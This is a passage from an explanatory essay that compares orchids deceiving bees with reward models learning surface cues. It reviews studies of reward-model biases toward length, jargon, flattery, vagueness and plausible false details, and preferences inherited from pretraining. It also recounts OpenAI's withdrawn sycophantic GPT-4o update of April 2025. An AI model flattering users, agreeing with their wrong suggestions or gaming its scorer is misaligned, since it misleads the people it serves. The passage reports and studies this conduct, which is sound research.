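Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. In most experiments, researchers held out flower stalks to foraging insects, which shows how an insect behaves once it arrives but not how many would have come on their own. Johnson and Nilsson added nectar to growing plants, but only once in the season. In the experiment on *Dactylorhiza sambucina*, the elder-flowered orchid, researchers added nectar to plants growing in Czech meadows and renewed it every day for a week.

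The increase in pollinated flowers in that experiment is the best evidence that a lack of nectar reduces an orchid's pollination. It doesn't refute the cross-pollination explanation, because the researchers recorded only whether a stigma had pollen, not which plant the pollen came from. Some of the additional pollinated flowers probably received pollen from their own plant, and self-pollination is known to harm the offspring of this species.

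The trap may explain why nectar had no such effect on the lady's slipper. The elder-flowered orchids had about twelve open flowers each, all in one spike, so a bee that found sugar in one could easily try the next. The Ohio plants had two to four flowers, and their nectar lay at the bottom of the pouch, where a bee could reach it only after falling in. Walsh and Michaels suspect that the shape of the flower limits pollination more than the lack of nectar does.

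### Saved nectar or cross-pollination

None of these experiments tests whether plants benefit from saving nectar, because the researchers supplied the sugar instead of the plants. The saving could therefore add to whatever a plant gains from cross-pollination. A direct test would require counting seeds over several years from plants of one species that differ in how much nectar they make.

For now, the cross-pollination explanation has better support. Added nectar increased self-pollination in the slipper orchid and in *Anacamptis morio*, and the Ohio seeds show that self-pollination can be very harmful. Whether avoiding it benefits the plant overall depends on how many visits the plant loses by offering no nectar. In the averages that Ackerman and colleagues cite, orchids with food are pollinated at 1.8 times the rate of orchids without. An increase that large would more than make up for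 the losses calculated for Ohio. But the averages compare different species, and adding nectar to a deceptive orchid often increases pollination much less or not at all.

Evidence from whole species is also missing. Plants that often pollinate themselves tend to lose their most harmful recessive mutations, because more of their offspring inherit two copies and die. If deceptive orchids have long cross-pollinated more than other orchids, they should carry more of these mutations. Jersáková and colleagues found no evidence in the literature that they do.

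They suggest that deception works mainly where pollinators are plentiful, and that nectar or self-pollination works better where insects are consistently scarce. Pollinators were plentiful at the Ohio site, where Walsh and Michaels estimated more than one bee for every two square metres in five minutes of watching. The orchids grew about three to the square metre, so a bee that left one plant had another within easy reach. Where orchids grow far apart, the same bee might never find a second one, and its visit would produce no cross-pollination.

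## Reward models tested by changing one surface feature

Researchers used an ultraviolet filter on the donkey orchid's petals to change one feature of the flower and see whether bees responded to it. Computer scientists can test a reward model in much the same way. They make a counterfactual pair, two language model answers that differ in only one feature, and check which the reward model scores higher.

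In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed in one surface feature. They did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Comparing the scores of ordinary long and short answers would not have isolated the effect of length, because long answers also tend to contain more information.

### Rewriting an answer twice

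A language model can produce the altered answer, but when asked to change one thing it often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They measured how starting a review with a vowel, which should make no difference, affects a reward model's score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing those two versions would conclude that the vowel had lowered the score by two points.

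They solve this by rewriting the review a second time so that it starts with a vowel again. The typos stay corrected and the score stays at −5.6. The difference between the two rewritten versions is zero, which is the right result.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of the feature, and then rewrote that version with less of it. The researchers compared only the two rewrites. In one example, about the health benefits of exercise, the plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the version with jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation and promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

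The second rewrite cancels an unwanted change only if that change is equally likely in both directions. This is true of corrected typos but less so of changes in content. The jargon example adds a claim about the breakdown of fat, and the length example adds jogging and a daily target of 30 minutes. GPT-4o was told to touch on more aspects of the topic when making an answer vaguer, and to explain a single aspect in more depth when making it less vague. A reward model that prefers the vague answer may be responding to its wider coverage.

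### Skew and miscalibration

Each feature was tested with 100 questions. The questions for length, lists and jargon were short ones that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. The flattery questions had to express an opinion that the answer could agree with, such as that modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a good answer has to be specific.

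The researchers tested four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of human choices. They also tested three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) by asking them directly which answer was better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because that required expert knowledge.

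Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the altered answer higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. A reward model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose it chooses the altered answer in the first five of ten pairs, while people choose it in the last five. Both choose the altered answer half the time, but miscalibration is 100% because they disagree about every pair.

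Ideally, a reward model's skew matches people's own, which may be above or below 50%. If a list makes an answer easier to read, people will prefer the list, and the reward model should too.

### Where models and people differed

Overall, the models chose the altered answer in more than 60% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The results varied widely between features.

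| Feature added | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models and people both preferred answers with lists. The models chose the answer with jargon more than twice as often as people did, though still in fewer than half of the pairs. They usually chose the longer answer, whereas people usually chose the shorter one. The models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, considerably more often than people did.

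The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, but the commercial models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. This matters for training because developers increasingly use such models in place of human judges.

On average, the amount of a feature in an answer correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's. Both correlations are modest on a scale from −1 to 1.

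The reward models disagreed with people on about 15% of the list pairs and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Some of that gap has a simple cause. If two judges each choose the list in 89.5% of pairs, they will disagree on only about 19% even if their choices are unrelated:

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 0.19

The reward models did only a little better than that. For jargon, unrelated choices would give

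0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

and the actual disagreement was above 50%. So on jargon, the reward models agreed with people no more often than if their choices had nothing to do with each other.

### How firm the human judgements are

The human majority is a noisy standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. If u is the share of unanimous votes, then

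agreement = u + (1 − u) × 2/3

For length, agreement was 71.9%, which makes u, the share of unanimous judgments, about 16%. For flattery, u was about 22%. Three people choosing by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the real judges could also call a tie. When people are this divided, a reward model can disagree with the majority without making a clear mistake.

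The judges agreed most about vagueness, where about 57% of votes were unanimous. But they had designed the study, so they may have been quicker than other readers to notice and dislike a vague answer.

The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The difference between people and reward models on length is well outside that margin, but small differences such as the one on flattery are not. All the questions were in English and asked for a single reply, so the results may not apply to long conversations, where flattery could build up.

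### How a small regularity becomes a strong preference

To find out where these preferences came from, the team examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection. People had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these shares into points. If a reward model knew nothing about two answers except which one had the feature, the best fit to the data would add this much to its score:

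lists: ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points

jargon: ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points

In ordinary pairs, 0.18 points hardly matter because differences in content affect the score more. In a counterfactual pair, the content is supposed to be equal, so the 0.18 points decide every outcome. A preference that people showed in 54% of cases could in principle produce a skew of 100%. The skew for jargon was 47.5%, so the reward models had learned more than this one rule, or the rewriting had changed something else that they scored.

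Training the policy can magnify the preference for jargon again. With β at 0.1, the value used earlier, a bonus of 0.18 points makes an answer with jargon about 5.8 times as likely as an otherwise equal answer without it. The people who made the original choices favored jargon by 1.2 to 1.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models learned simple rules, such as that longer answers are better, and then memorised the individual training pairs that broke them. Memorising these exceptions reduces errors on the training data but doesn't help with new answers, which the reward model still scores by the rule.

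Such a rule can fit the data and still be wrong, as happened with jargon. People slightly favoured jargon in the training examples but chose it in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that judges notice jargon more when little else differs. Jargon in ordinary answers may also often come with expertise, which people liked, while the rewriting added only the jargon. In that case jargon is a surface cue, like the colour of a flower without nectar.

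The training data explain some of the reward models' preferences better than others. For length, flattery and vagueness, the features correlated with people's choices in the training examples about as they did in the counterfactual test. The people who labelled the data therefore showed no extra preference for vague answers for the reward models to learn. A direct test would train two reward models on collections that differ only in how often people chose answers with the feature. In a related experiment, the team retrained the reward models on pairs that penalised a feature, which reduced the skew.

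### Newer reward models and length

The reward models in that study date from 2024, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them more recent, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. Padding does not change whether an answer is correct, so a good reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length.

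The oldest of the five reward models could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models chose a short wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded than when it was short. Their developers had selected training data to discourage padding, and seem to have overdone it.

Other preferences have persisted. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt. Adding the same admission to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A recent model had the lowest rate, but another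 recent one reached 58%.

Even the older evidence on length is weaker than it looks. When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They concluded that the apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method on different models and still found a preference for length. Length is a poor standard example of a surface cue because some reward models overvalue it, some undervalue it, and part of its apparent effect comes from the content of longer answers.

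### Evidence that reward models follow content

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models rely mainly on wording, using pairs of well-written answers, only one of which addressed what a particular user cared about. They had a language model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the models respond to meaning.

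The result rules out a strong dependence on particular words. It is weaker evidence about length or lists, which a paraphrase can leave mostly unchanged. The reward models were also only 60% to 68% accurate before paraphrasing. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length and the frequency of words like "the" and "of", reached 61% to 65% after training on similar pairs. The starting accuracies in this test also do not match the paper's main results. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 62.0% in this test but averaged 68.5% in the main results, a larger gap than any that paraphrasing produced.

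The reward models had no access to the users' profiles, so they could not base their scores on what each person wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' better-than-chance accuracy to an overlap between personal preferences and general ones, such as clear structure and practical advice. Clear structure is partly a matter of form, so it is hard to tell here whether the models followed general preferences or surface cues.

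### Looking for biases without a list

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features they had chosen in advance, but in 2026 several teams tried to find such preferences without naming the features first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model a set of answers with their scores and asked it to guess which features raised the score. Other language models then added or removed each feature to make counterfactual pairs. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it and a capable language model, standing in for human judges, did not. The method then varied the most promising guesses and tested them again.

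The search covered one leading reward model, the same Skywork model that appears in the paraphrasing test, and 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates, of which ten held up on new questions. The strangest candidate was three spaces between words instead of one. The search came across it by accident, after one of the sampled answers contained a typo:

| Round | Feature added | Average change in score |
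|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling mistakes | −0.40 |
| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 |
| 3 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

A preference for triple spaces is unexpected, and it is hard to see how people's choices could have taught it to the model. It may also never affect training, because language models rarely write triple spaces. Wang and colleagues note that a bias in the reward model affects training only if the policy produces the feature often enough for the score to reinforce it. Similarly, an orchid species cannot exploit a bee's preference for a colour that none of its flowers have.

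For questions about events that never happened, adding plausible false details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would prefer the version with false details. The language model acting as judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

Some preferences also depended on the type of question. Lists raised the reward model's scores for answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of questions, where bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised scores. A single figure for the effect of lists on a reward model's scores can therefore be misleading.

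He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why one answer had scored higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training on feedback from these tests, the model produced explanations that passed both only 38% to 48% of the time. The training material included the altered pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the search was not entirely free of preset ideas.

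The data used to test reward models can also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used set of test questions, for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In the mathematics questions, an instructional opening was a stronger sign of a preferred answer than correctness was. In the questions about factual accuracy, the distinguishing feature was headings. A reward model that had learned these cues could score well on the test for the wrong reasons.

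### Reward models inside a company

Most of this evidence comes from open reward models, which anyone can download and test. The companies that make the most widely used chatbots keep theirs private, but OpenAI has published two studies of its own. In the first, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write grading instructions. They rewarded it according to how well a second model could reproduce the reward model's choices by following those instructions.

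They did this for two reward models, one trained on the choices of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies. According to the instructions, the first favoured answers that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise. It also favoured concrete results such as code or lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The second penalised invented details and unnecessary extras. The two groups had also seen different questions and answers, so taste alone does not explain the contrast. The instructions for ordinary users reproduced only about 76% of the reward model's choices, so they leave out a good deal of its behaviour.

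The second study, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), began after users noticed that the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The company compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended this, and the habit of mentioning these creatures also spread to answers outside that personality. The comparison used unedited answers the models had written during training, so the ones with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the word "goblin" in those answers and scoring them again would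 show how much of the preference was for the creature itself.

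## Preferences that reward models keep from pretraining

Reward models get only some of their preferences from people's choices. Each usually starts as a language model that has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that this language model provides the understanding of meaning needed for scoring. Before it is trained on people's choices, it already links some words and ideas more closely than others. Two reward models trained on the same choices could therefore end up with different preferences if they started from different language models.

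The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next word already contains a general reward model. The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-perfect experts, which is not true of most internet text. Researchers therefore have to measure what a particular reward model has kept from its language model.

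### Scoring every word

Nobody can score every possible answer to a question, but there are few enough one-word answers to score them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The entries include words, pieces of words, computer code and emoji. Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, has about 128,000 entries, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000.

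One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, higher than words such as "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36.

The second model liked love almost as much, though. It gave "LOVE" 3.25 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a near tie:

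sigmoid(3.36 − 3.25) ≈ 0.53

In the Gemma-based model, "freedom" is not among the top twenty entries, so it scores at least about 0.7 points below "LOVE". That gap corresponds to a prediction that at least two thirds of people would choose love over freedom. The Llama-based model scores the two words almost equally.

Across all ten reward models, the base model by itself accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the vocabulary. Most of that 27% overlapped with variation explained by the models' positions on a public leaderboard. When the analysis included leaderboard position, the base model's contribution was small and only marginally significant. The ten models are also a poor sample for separating these influences, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

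### Achievement and relationships

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This time they scored a few hundred words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. Some of the words, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and others, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

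When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, two results drawn at random, one from each group, would differ in the same direction as the averages about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

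The Llama-based models' leaning toward achievement is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring vocabulary entries, Gemma-based models had on average five relationship words and no achievement words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words, so they too favored relationships.

When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the scores depended on what the words mean as answers, because a general preference for the word "love" would raise its score for either question. With a second dictionary, of moral terms, the difference between Llama and Gemma also reversed for words about care, but for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity it was in the same direction for both questions. The differences in those three categories may have more to do with the words than with values.

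### The same leaning in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. Llama ranked the achievement words higher as answers to the positive questions, while Gemma ranked the relationship words higher, and the pattern again reversed for the negative questions. This held for both the versions tuned to follow instructions and those that had only been pretrained.

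They also compared the two language models over their whole shared vocabulary. The formula that predicts a policy's new probabilities from the scores also works in reverse, giving the score that would have produced a known change:

score = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, as if someone had trained the first into the second, and asked which words that imaginary training had favoured. The raw formula exaggerates changes in words that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied the logarithm by the word's average probability in the two models. Suppose a word goes from 10% to 50%. Its weighted score is

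0.3 × ln(5) ≈ 0.48

A fragment whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its weighted score is only about 0.000003.

"Freedom" scored highest for "the greatest thing ever", and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". The researchers repeated this for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size. The researchers didn't identify what in the training text made the two families differ.

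### Same choices, different base

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both so that only the base model differed. The main run used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Every 1,000 steps, the team saved a copy of each model and scored every token in its vocabulary.

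The gap between the two models was widest in the first saved copies, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then levelled off. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy".

The levelling off may say less about stubborn preferences than it seems to. Each step used 16 comparisons, so after 4,000 steps the models had seen

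4,000 × 16 = 64,000

of the 77,000. Most of the remaining steps were a second pass through the same material. The models may have stopped converging partly because they had little new to learn from, and the runs with other amounts of data fit this explanation.

| Comparisons used | Base models | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 to 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remained |
| 106,000 | Llama and Gemma | Mostly closed |
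| 106,000 | Qwen and either of the others | Remained |
| More than 630,000, by another developer | Llama and Gemma | Large |

The number of comparisons mattered, but their source made little difference. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored relationship words even more than Gemma did. In the main run, the gap between Qwen and the other models did not shrink and may have grown.

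The last row looks like the best evidence that an inherited leaning can survive a lot of training, but that developer used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings. The "love" and "freedom" models from 2025 belong to the same series, so the method could have exaggerated the most memorable example of inheritance.

The team's method may have had a similar effect, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full retraining might erase more of what the reward models inherited. The runs also began with the instruction-tuned versions of the language models, so some of the inherited preferences could come from Meta's and Google's later tuning. It is unlikely that all of them do, because the purely pretrained versions show a matching pattern.

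### Comparison with an inborn preference

The preferences a reward model keeps from pretraining resemble a bee's inborn preference for certain colours. Both exist before the experience that is supposed to shape the response, and both can persist after some of it. A flower or a policy that happens to match such a preference benefits immediately.

But pretraining is a kind of experience. Gemma's association of "love" with "the greatest thing ever" presumably comes from human writing, whereas the bumblebees reared in the dark had never seen a coloured flower. A bee that has fed for weeks in one meadow and then moves to another would be a closer match for a pretrained model. The difference between the bees does not affect the deception, since either bee arrives with a preference that the new flowers did not create.

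Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so a reward model that favours one of them is not making the same mistake as one that favours empty jargon. The experiments show that a preference can pass from a language model to a reward model and survive training on people's choices. They don't show that reward models acquire a preference for length, lists or flattery in the same way, and Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to people's choices.

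One-word answers may also exaggerate the effect. Gumbert's experienced bumblebees reverted to their inborn preferences when every available colour was very different from the one they knew. A single word is also very different from the paragraphs that people usually compare, so a reward model may rely mostly on its pretraining to score it. The 2025 study found similar preferences in longer high-scoring answers, but a search algorithm had assembled those answers, and many were barely grammatical. Repeating the controlled runs with ordinary answers about achievement and relationships would show how much these preferences matter in practice.

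### Frequent words and familiar text

A preference for common words would be closer to a surface cue, because a word's frequency is weak evidence of whether it is a good answer. Christian and colleagues (2025) compared the scores with word frequencies in English, then repeated the analysis controlling for whether each word is pleasant or unpleasant. The table shows how many of the ten reward models scored frequent words significantly higher.

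| Question | Frequency alone | Allowing for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Pleasant words tend to be common, which explains most of the preference for frequent words when the question asks for the best thing. It can't explain why eight models still favoured frequent words when the question asked for the worst thing, since pleasant words are bad answers to that question. The researchers suspect that this preference comes from pretraining, because a model that predicts text has to give common words higher probabilities.

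People's choices are another possible source of a preference for familiar text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) cite work which found that people favour such text when they compare answers. They also followed two families of language models through training and asked each version which of two stories was better. In one family, the pretrained version already preferred the more predictable story, by about two percentage points in a typical pair. Later training barely changed this preference, though the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a doubling. The other family had no such preference at the start and did not clearly acquire one. The experiment used language models as judges, without a separate reward model.

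Familiarity may also help explain why such judges favour text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that controlling for how predictable a text was to the judge reduced this favouritism by 61%. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Those language models wrote many of the answers in public preference datasets, so the reward models could have learned these preferences from that data.

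### Biases that appear after pretraining

Studies of language models disagree about how much pretraining determines, partly because they measure different things. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two pretrained models on both models' instruction data, then tested for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The patterns of bias grouped more by base model than by instruction data, although the groups were loose. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the base model affected how models balanced honesty against kindness more than the feedback data did.

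Giving in to a user's suggestion seems to have a different origin. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C, and counted how often models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one. The pretrained Llama model did so 11 times and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. The pretrained model may have had fewer correct answers to abandon, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Gemma and two other model families showed the same pattern.

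Qwen was the exception, with 5,580 cases before tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, which may be why Qwen already had the bias before tuning. If so, a bias that one model learns from people's choices can pass to the next model through pretraining.

The three 8-billion-parameter reward models that Fein and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison between the base model and the later training.

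| Training | Base model | Preferred the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen | 24% |
| Skywork | Llama | 31% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama | 58% |

Changing the base model made a difference of 7 percentage points, while changing the training made a difference of about 27. The comparison covers only three reward models, but it is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that agreement with the user depends mostly on what happens after pretraining.

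## Answers that people themselves reward, and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they can learn to reward a surface cue that sways people, even when training works as intended. People don't always know what has swayed them, so researchers can look for such cues by comparing what people say they want with how they rate actual answers.

### What people say they want and what they rate highly

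In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made this comparison using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 with 1,396 participants in 35 countries. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them. Among the seven qualities the study used, helpfulness averaged 90, factual content 89 and agreement with the person's own values 54. Participants then held conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening question, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The study covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

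Of the twelve text features that Chen and colleagues measured in the answers, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. The table shows how much the rating changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than other answers to the same question. The figures control for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

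| Feature | In the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes | +0.05 |

The effect of length is clear but modest. The best and worst answers to a question typically differed by 52 points, about nine times the effect of length. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

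The comparison also favoured length because a computer can count words exactly. To measure factual content, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, and that count was almost unrelated to how factual the participants found an answer. The stronger association for length than for this crude measure doesn't mean that people care more about length than about facts.

People's stated priorities did predict their ratings when the researchers measured each model's qualities by other participants' opinions instead of by text features. People who put more weight on a quality gave higher ratings to the models that others had found strong in it. Stated priorities predicted almost nothing about how people responded to length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight.

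### Whether longer answers are better

Participants found longer answers more factual and informative. They may have been right, because a longer answer can hold more facts, but nobody checked the answers independently. The answers were capped in length and short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Many participants may have rewarded length because they wanted more information.

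This could explain why people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test usually preferred the shorter answer, since the longer one was meant to add no content. The answers in that test also came from a newer model, and people may have found them long enough already.

Experts respond to length too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers which of two they preferred. The better document was almost always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the best one, and showed 300 such pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. Their preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

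Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length from everything else with a simple model. Suppose that length adds L percentage points to the preference for the longer document, and that the other differences add Q points to the preference for the best one:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the best document's original advantage was associated with its length. This may overstate the bias, because the rewritten documents may also have contained more useful analysis. The follow-up had only twelve lawyers, and the fall in preference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 41 points.

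Longer answers may also be worse for the reader. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that for each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply, the odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn were about 20% lower. Among replies of the same length, those with concrete explanations were followed by better understanding. The study did not deliberately vary reply length, though, so the longer replies may have gone to students who were already more confused.

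### The update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and quickly withdrew it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. The company published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

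Before release, the company ran its usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good metrics and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

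The user trial was a weak check on the new training signal. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and product use. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter more and also do better in the trial.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

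Employees gave The New York Times a somewhat different account, reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return to this version daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' version suggests that the problem was better understood at the time than OpenAI's account implies.

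OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, but this did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI is less certain about why the model became sycophantic than about what it changed, what its tests showed and when it withdrew the update. In April, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In May, it gave a more careful explanation, which it called an "early assessment". It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect.

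An invented example shows how a new signal could do this while the main one stays the same. Suppose that training adds the two signals together:

total score = main score + w × thumbs score

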